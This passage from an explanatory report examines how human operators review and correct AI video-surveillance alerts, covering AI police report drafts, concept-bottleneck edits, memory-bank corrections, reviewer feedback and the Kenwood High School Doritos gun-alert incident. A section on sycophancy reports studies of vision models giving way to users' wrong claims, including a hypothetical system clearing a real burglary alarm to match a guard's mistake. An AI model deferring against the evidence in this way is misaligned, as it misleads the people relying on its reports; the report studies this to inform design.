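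Chang and colleagues tested a product released in December 2024, and newer ones may be more reliable. Both studies were also small, and neither was designed to measure what proportion of errors people catch. They do show well that people who can't look at a scene check its description against what they know, hear and touch, and struggle to check it when these provide no clue.

An operator watching too many feeds has fewer of these clues. The person with the bag of salad was holding it, had a particular question in mind and was dealing with one object. Participants reported that they weren't in a hurry in 85% of the exchanges they logged at home and elsewhere. Operators get alerts they didn't ask for, about many places at once, and they can't touch a door or hear whether anyone is forcing it. They may also learn of their mistakes late or not at all. A blind person who follows bad directions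 to the stairs soon finds out, but a guard who dismisses a real intruder might not know until stock is found missing the next morning.

The operator's great advantage is being able to open the clip. Operators lose it when they get only a text alert on a phone, or when they have too much work to watch the clip, and they must then rely on background knowledge. A guard who knows about the Tuesday deliveries may well doubt the report of the crowbar, while a temporary replacement has no reason to.

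### Police officers reviewing AI drafts

Police officers who check an AI-drafted report are better placed to catch mistakes than a remote operator, because they were at the scene. Axon's Draft One, which hundreds of American police departments use, transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and drafts a report from the transcript for the officer to edit and approve. Because it works from audio, its use provides evidence about how people review machine-written text, but not about how they review descriptions of video.

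In *AI is writing police reports*, Fradella and White (2026) conclude that the early evidence is unpromising. The studies they draw on, including one from 2024 with 85 officers and 755 reports, indicate that AI report-writing tools don't save time and can introduce errors even when officers review the drafts. They also describe an Australian test in which one such tool, Draft One, wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. In the footage, the woman said there had been no threats. The officer caught the error, but was testing the tool on an old case and had reason to look for mistakes.

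Officers who correct a draft have to check it against their memory or the recording, and doing this carefully can take as long as writing the report themselves. If they skip the check, they save time but leave the errors in. The same is true of a guard's log, where a delivery wrongly described as a break-in could stay on record for months after everyone has forgotten what happened.

### Why text helps in some cases and harms in others

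In the robot studies, people knew that the robot had failed, and the text supplied a fact they needed to diagnose the failure. In the studies of X-rays and drone alerts, doctors and drone participants had to judge whether a conclusion was right, and the text supported that conclusion whether or not it was right. A dock system is safer when it reports what it failed to do, such as losing sight of the man behind the van, than when it gives reasons to believe he is an intruder. The guard can act on a report of a failure without first accepting the system's conclusion about the man.

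Being able to see the evidence helps people catch a machine's mistakes but doesn't guarantee that they will. The car passengers could compare a sentence about a cyclist with a pedestrian in plain view. The doctors could see every X-ray, but the written explanations still persuaded them to accept wrong advice, because faint shadows on a lung are open to interpretation. Footage of the dock contains both clear and ambiguous evidence. Most guards would notice that an alert had counted three men when there was only one. But if a man is holding a blurred grey object, a guard who has just read "crowbar" may mistake it for one.

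Agreeing with the system also does more harm when the system is wrong more often. The advice was wrong 30% of the time in both the X-ray and the drone experiments. Alarms at a warehouse could be wrong far more often, because real break-ins are rare. If a dock has one burglary a year and two false alarms a week, 104 of its 105 alarms are false. A description that makes guards more likely to believe an alarm would then do harm almost every time it changed their judgment.

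Guards who get that many false alarms may stop believing any alarm, including a real one. None of these experiments ran long enough to test this. With clips that the system labels "no threat", the opposite problem is that guards may trust it too much. Nearly all of those labels would be right, so a guard who always agreed with them would rarely be wrong, but would miss a burglary that the system described as a delivery.

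A company could adapt Nguyen and colleagues' method to measure this with its own guards. It would need recorded clips where it knows what happened, including many that the system judged wrongly. In some of those, the system should have described a harmless event accurately but labelled it an intrusion. Guards would judge each clip themselves, read the alert and then decide again. If a guard's first judgement was right on 20 clips with wrong alerts, and the guard kept that judgement on 12 of them, the guard's self-reliance would be 0.6. The company could then repeat the test with boxes drawn on the footage, or with a list of specific things to check, and see whether self-reliance rises without guards also rejecting more correct alerts.

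## Whether operators' corrections and context change what happens next

When a guard notices that the system has mistaken a contractor's pipe for a crowbar, the effect of the correction depends on which part of the system it applies to. The guard can override the verdict, edit the description, add a standing rule in words, or have the system keep the case as an example. The contractor will be back next Tuesday, so the correction has to stop tonight's alarm and prevent another one next week.

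| Correction | Tonight's alarm | Next Tuesday's alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding the verdict | Stops | Goes off again |
| Editing the description | May stop, if the system computes its verdict from the text | Probably goes off again |
| Adding a rule in words | May stop, if the system checks the clip again | May not go off, if the next description fits the rule |
| Storing the case or retraining on it | May stop, if the system can use the example at once | May not go off, if the system treats the next delivery as similar |

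### Overriding one verdict

When a guard opens the clip, recognises the contractor and presses "false alarm", the guard's decision replaces the system's verdict, however the system reached it, but changes nothing else. The log still describes a man forcing a door, and the model that wrote that description is the same as before. If the contractor comes every Tuesday, the guard will dismiss about 50 such alarms a year, and may well dismiss another when a stranger is at the door.

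An override can carry more information than a "dismiss" button collects. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MonitorVLM-v2*, describe a system that monitors an underground mine for breaches of 35 safety rules. It writes no descriptions. For each three-second stretch of video with a person in it, a vision-language model outputs a single token, which stands for one of the rules or for "no violation". A person must confirm the result before the system records it. The number of options this reviewer gets depends on the entropy of the model's probabilities:

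H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is near zero when one answer has almost all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over several answers. The threshold in the mine is 0.001, so the reviewer receives a single answer only when the model gives it a probability of at least about 99.99%. Otherwise the reviewer chooses from the three most likely answers. The model's first choice was right for 602 of 862 test events. Wu and colleagues count another 247 as recovered through the list of three, which seems to assume that the reviewer always picks correctly.

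A dock system could offer "intrusion", "delivery" and "person waiting" as options in the same way. A guard who picked "delivery" would record what the event was, which is more useful for later training than recording only that the alarm was false.

### Editing the description

When a guard changes a description from "forcing a door with a crowbar" to "unloading a pipe from a van", the system can recompute its verdict only if it bases that verdict on the description. If it does, the guard finds out immediately whether the edit was enough to clear the alarm.

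The edit changes only one sentence, so the same model will probably write "crowbar" again the next time the camera records a similar grey streak. A correct edit can also fail to clear the alarm if the score comes from something else, such as the man's path in Mumcu and colleagues' combined system. The system also recalculates the score when the guard's edit is wrong, so a guard who mistakes a burglar's crowbar for a pipe could clear a real alarm by changing a few words.

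Researchers have studied this kind of edit closely in concept bottleneck models, which use a fixed list of named features, called concepts, instead of a sentence. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues describe a design in which one network estimates the concepts from the picture and a second computes the answer from those estimates alone. They tested it on photographs of birds, with concepts such as wing colour, and on knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs. When they replaced wrong concept values with the right ones, as an expert might, the final answers became more accurate.

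Suppose a dock system estimates four concepts, each from 0 to 1, and raises the alarm when this score is above 0.3:

score = 0.5 × crowbar + 0.4 × forcing − 0.4 × van + 0.1 × night

For the contractor, it estimates 0.9 for the crowbar, 0.8 for forcing, 0.1 for the van and 1 for night.

| Guard's edit | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | On |
| Van set to 1 | 0.47 | On |
| Crowbar set to 0 | 0.38 | On |
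| Crowbar and forcing both set to 0 | 0.06 | Off |

Removing the crowbar isn't enough, because the system treats "forcing" as a separate finding, even though the same misreading probably produced both. A guard who removed only the crowbar might conclude that the system had ignored the correction.

Later work found less obvious ways for edits to fail. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) examines how the first network can use a concept's exact value to pass on extra information. The difference between estimates of 0.8 and 0.9 for "crowbar" might then carry information unrelated to crowbars. If the second network has learned to rely on that information, a guard who changes the estimate to 0 also removes the extra information.

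Some newer models deliberately carry extra information alongside the named concepts, which can make them more accurate. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that when pictures differ from the training data, this extra information can keep the models from improving properly even when researchers correct the concepts. At the dock, corrections might therefore help least in snow or under a broken light, when the guard is most likely to need them.

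A guard also can't edit a concept that isn't on the list. The list in the example has no entry for permission, the fact that settles the contractor's case. The guard could include permission in a free-text description, but then couldn't calculate the new score by hand, as anyone can with four weights. Because a network turns the text into a vector, the guard has to try an edit to see what it does.

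### When the model agrees too easily

Many systems let people correct a description by replying to it. When the guard types "that's a pipe" and the model's reply matches the correction, the model may have produced that reply without processing the clip again. The same doubt arose with the description app for blind people.

Researchers call a model's tendency to give way to users sycophancy. In *Flattery in Motion*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that tests whether video models abandon what the video shows when the user's wording favours a wrong answer. They suggest that selecting the most relevant frames first could reduce the problem. In *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025) found that models gave way much more readily when working from images than from text. Ordinary training to resist misleading users also made the models reject users who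 were right. Pi and colleagues therefore trained models to reason about whether the user's statement was misleading or corrective before answering.

A dock system could give too much or too little weight to what a guard tells it. With too much, a guard who asks "isn't that a pipe?" will get a yes whether the man is holding a pipe or a crowbar, so the answer is not evidence. During a real burglary, a tired guard might type "it's only the plumber", and the system might rewrite its description to match and clear the alarm. The log would then appear to contain independent support for the guard's mistake. With too little, the system would keep reporting a crowbar to a guard who has walked over and touched the pipe.

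The system should probably handle claims about what the picture shows differently from claims about permission. It can check "that's a pipe" against a fresh description written without that claim in the prompt, as Kumar did with video citations. Footage can't confirm "he's allowed to be here", so the system can only check whether the person who typed it has the authority to decide. In both cases the guard can make the final decision, but the log should record the system's account and the guard's separately, for example "system: long metal object, possibly a crowbar" and "guard, 2:14 a.m.: pipe, known contractor".

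### Adding a standing rule

A rule such as "contractors unload here until ten" is meant to change the system's later judgments as well as the current one. In systems that can use such rules, it takes effect without retraining, and anyone can read, question or delete it. The rule also supplies context that corrected clips don't make explicit, however many there are, such as the time when the contractors' permission ends.

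But the sentence is ambiguous. The contractor is covered at 2:10 a.m. if "ten" means ten in the morning and the rule has no starting time, but not if it means ten at night. The system also has to check the time separately, because Cerberus compares captions with rules by how similar their meanings are, and "a man is unloading a pipe" is about as similar to this rule at noon as at midnight.

The rule helps only if the model describes the scene correctly. If it writes "a man is forcing a door with a crowbar" again next Tuesday, that sentence won't resemble a rule about unloading, and the alarm will probably go off as before. A camera generally can't tell a contractor from a burglar with a van and a high-visibility jacket, so a loosely worded rule could also suppress the alarm during a burglary, which is worse than a false alarm. A safer rule would specify the company, door, days and hours,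 include the van's number plate if the camera can read it, and expire when the contract does.

A bad rule affects every later alarm it matches, so it matters who can add one. *Beyond the Interface* (Mafi, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) analysed 269 comments from interviews and focus groups on video analytics. Participants came from organisations such as universities, police forces, detention facilities and shops. They wanted to know how a system produced its alerts but did not want every user to have access to its settings. They expected designated people to be responsible for the main configuration. A warehouse could follow this by letting the guard's rule apply for one night and having a supervisor approve or reject it in the morning.

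A model trained on a fixed set of rules may memorise what each rule number means and never use the rule's wording. Wu and colleagues tried to prevent this by shuffling the numbers before every pass through the training data, so that the model had to rely on the current list for each number's meaning. Models trained this way were more accurate than models trained with fixed numbers. The team hoped the method would also let a mine change its rules, but they don't report testing it with a new rule.

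### Storing the case as an example

The guard can also mark the clip as normal and let the system learn from it. This can cover things that are hard to describe, such as what the contractor's van looks like from this camera in the rain. But the effect is harder to predict, because the guard supplies one example and the system determines which other clips count as similar.

Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, tested a simple form of operator correction on photographs of factory products. Their detector uses no text. It divides each picture into 784 patches, turns each patch into a vector, and compares the vectors with a bank of stored patches from normal products. The picture's score is the distance between its most unusual patch and the nine closest stored patches. When a reviewer marks a false alarm as normal,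 the software adds patches from that picture to the bank, which lowers the scores of similar pictures from then on without retraining the network.

In the main experiment, the bank started with patches from only ten normal pictures. Corrections then closed a median of 66% of the gap between this detector and one built from the full training set. For pictures of transistors, for example, the AUC on unseen pictures rose from 0.656 to 0.857, compared with 0.962 for the full set:

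(0.857 − 0.656) ÷ (0.962 − 0.656) = 0.66

Twelve of the 15 types of product improved significantly, and none became significantly worse.

Corrections were riskier when the bank already covered normal products well. Adding every patch from each corrected picture made the detector significantly worse on unseen pictures for four types of product. Adding only patches that differed enough from stored ones removed the harm for all but one type. Whenever corrections failed, accuracy still rose on the corrected pictures. A warehouse that tested its system only on corrected clips could therefore see an improvement while the system got worse on others. It would need to test on clips never used for corrections.

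The method could not learn from missed defects. Removing stored patches that resembled a missed defect had almost no effect. When Abbas and colleagues added a second bank of known defects, the detector became much worse for two of the three products they tried it on. If the same holds for video, a guard could use this method to teach the system that pipe deliveries are normal, but not what a missed burglary looked like.

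Abbas and colleagues used the correct labels to simulate the reviewer, so the corrections were always right. A real reviewer would sometimes mark a defect as normal, and this would do the most damage to a small bank. One such mistake could add as many as 784 patches of a defective product to a bank that began with 78.

A system that stores normal activity as sentences, like Mumcu and colleagues' detector, has a similar danger. Suppose the guard marks the dock alarm as normal and the software stores the original caption, "a man is forcing a door with a crowbar". If a real burglar later got the same caption, it would match a stored normal sentence exactly and the anomaly score would be zero. Storing the corrected sentence about the pipe is safe, but it won't stop the alarm if the model writes "crowbar" again. Neither choice corrects the model's mistake about what the man is holding. To fix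 that, somebody has to retrain the model that writes the descriptions, or the detector has to compare the images as well.

### Learning from reviewers' labels

Mafi and colleagues built a system that collects this kind of feedback from people who use CCTV. When it detects something unusual, it uploads a clip of five to ten seconds and notifies the users, who answer a yes-or-no question about it. The software stores the answer as +1 or −1 and is designed to use it to update the detector. Once one user has answered, the clip disappears from everyone else's queue.

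This takes a guard very little time, but a mistaken answer can go into training without a second person checking it. An answer of "no" to the dock alarm also leaves out the reason, so the detector might learn to ignore pipes, vans, this man, or anyone at the door at that hour. Mafi and colleagues tested the detector on a set of shoplifting videos, where it found 30 of 40 events and raised 11 false alarms. They show how to collect corrections but didn't measure how the detector's results changed after feedback.

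Wu and colleagues measured the effect of operators' corrections on their system's accuracy. Before they put the system into regular use in the mine, safety inspectors reviewed its uncertain predictions and typical failures, corrected the labels, and returned 500 examples to the training set in each round. After four rounds, accuracy had risen from 69.84% to 77.21%, while a model that got no feedback stayed at about 69.90%.

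The inspectors gave feedback by choosing among rule numbers rather than writing free text. Wu and colleagues argue that this made the feedback practical, since checking a number is much easier than rewriting a model's reasoning. Across four models, training on rule numbers instead of written reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 4.66 percentage points but made the system about 19 times faster.

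The 2,000 corrected examples also enlarged a training set of 13,079 events by about 15%. Wu and colleagues did not compare them with 2,000 randomly chosen clips from the same mine, so some of the gain may have come from having more data. Abbas and colleagues made that comparison for pictures of toothbrushes. Correcting about 13 of the detector's errors raised its AUC to 0.972, while labelling the same number of random pictures raised it only to 0.901. Reviewing errors can therefore be a better use of people's time than labelling random examples, at least in that setting.

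The finished system then monitored ten cameras in the mine for four months. It identified 89 confirmed violations, compared with 32 found by the two inspectors who watched the same feeds. The system alone found 64, both found 25, and the inspectors alone found seven. The comparison favours the system because it ran for 24 hours a day and the inspectors covered 18. If violations had been spread evenly over the day, inspectors working at the same rate for 24 hours would have found about 43:

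32 × 24 ÷ 18 ≈ 43

The system would still have found about twice as many. But the team ran only the corrected model in the mine, so this result doesn't show what the feedback contributed.

### Kenwood High School

A correction also has to reach the other people who received the first message. On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system made by the company Omnilert flagged a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was holding a bag of Doritos. The alert contained images and video, not a written description, and Omnilert's own monitoring staff had reviewed it before passing it on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the following timeline:

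- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issued the alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety officials and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon".

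The override was correct and took two minutes. Eleven minutes later, the principal, who didn't know about the override, reported the alert. Police drew their guns, then handcuffed and searched the student. In a CNN story included in the AI Incident Database's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025), he recalled wondering whether he was about to die.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on its investigation in November 2025. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the office found that 15 people had received the alert, including ten from the police. Opening the footage is usually the right way to check an alert, but the reviewers' cancellation arrived as a text message, which someone who enlarged the image on a phone could overlook. The principal had opened the video and paused it to enlarge the picture, and noticed the cancellation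 only after police had cleared the school grounds.

The investigators also found that the alert had been triggered by the position and angle of the student's hand, not just the bag. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) adds that the software had also reacted to the reflective properties of what he was holding. The investigators found no racial bias in the software. The student's grandfather disputes this, and also questions whether the principal would have alerted the police if the student and his teammates, who are Black, had been white.

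These alerts were usually cancelled. Matthews reports that the inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded required notifying the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to 400 alerts and fewer than four calls to the police. Some of the alerts that didn't require police involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so they were not necessarily mistakes about what the camera showed.

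Under the district's procedure, only the safety department could validate an alert and call the police. Principals received alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". Marking the image itself as unconfirmed, and then as cancelled, would make an alert's status hard to miss. The district could instead send principals nothing until the reviewers had decided, but in a real shooting that could delay a warning to the people in the building by a minute or two.

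Even that wouldn't help if people forward copies. Four students, including the one with the crisps, sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert, which couldn't show a later cancellation. By the time the first officer arrived, the message had also become a description in words, "a suspicious person with a weapon", which omitted that software had raised the alarm and that three people had rejected it.

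The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and hold training twice a year. The district agreed and retrained administrators and police that November. Investigators could not confirm that the original training took place, because nobody could supply attendance records.

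*Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, proposes changes to dispatch and police response. Dispatch systems would log cancellations automatically, dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers would be told when a call had started with an AI alert. These steps would probably have stopped the response at Kenwood even though the principal had missed the message. Omnilert's statement to CNN that "the process functioned as intended" fairly describes the first two minutes, but not the next seventeen.

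The same failure could happen at the warehouse with a machine's description. If the night manager has already forwarded "a man is forcing a door with a crowbar" to the police, the guard's correction at 2:14 a.m. will fix the verdict and the log, but a patrol car will already be on its way. The system would have to send the correction to everyone who received the alert and require them to acknowledge it, and someone would have to phone the dispatcher.
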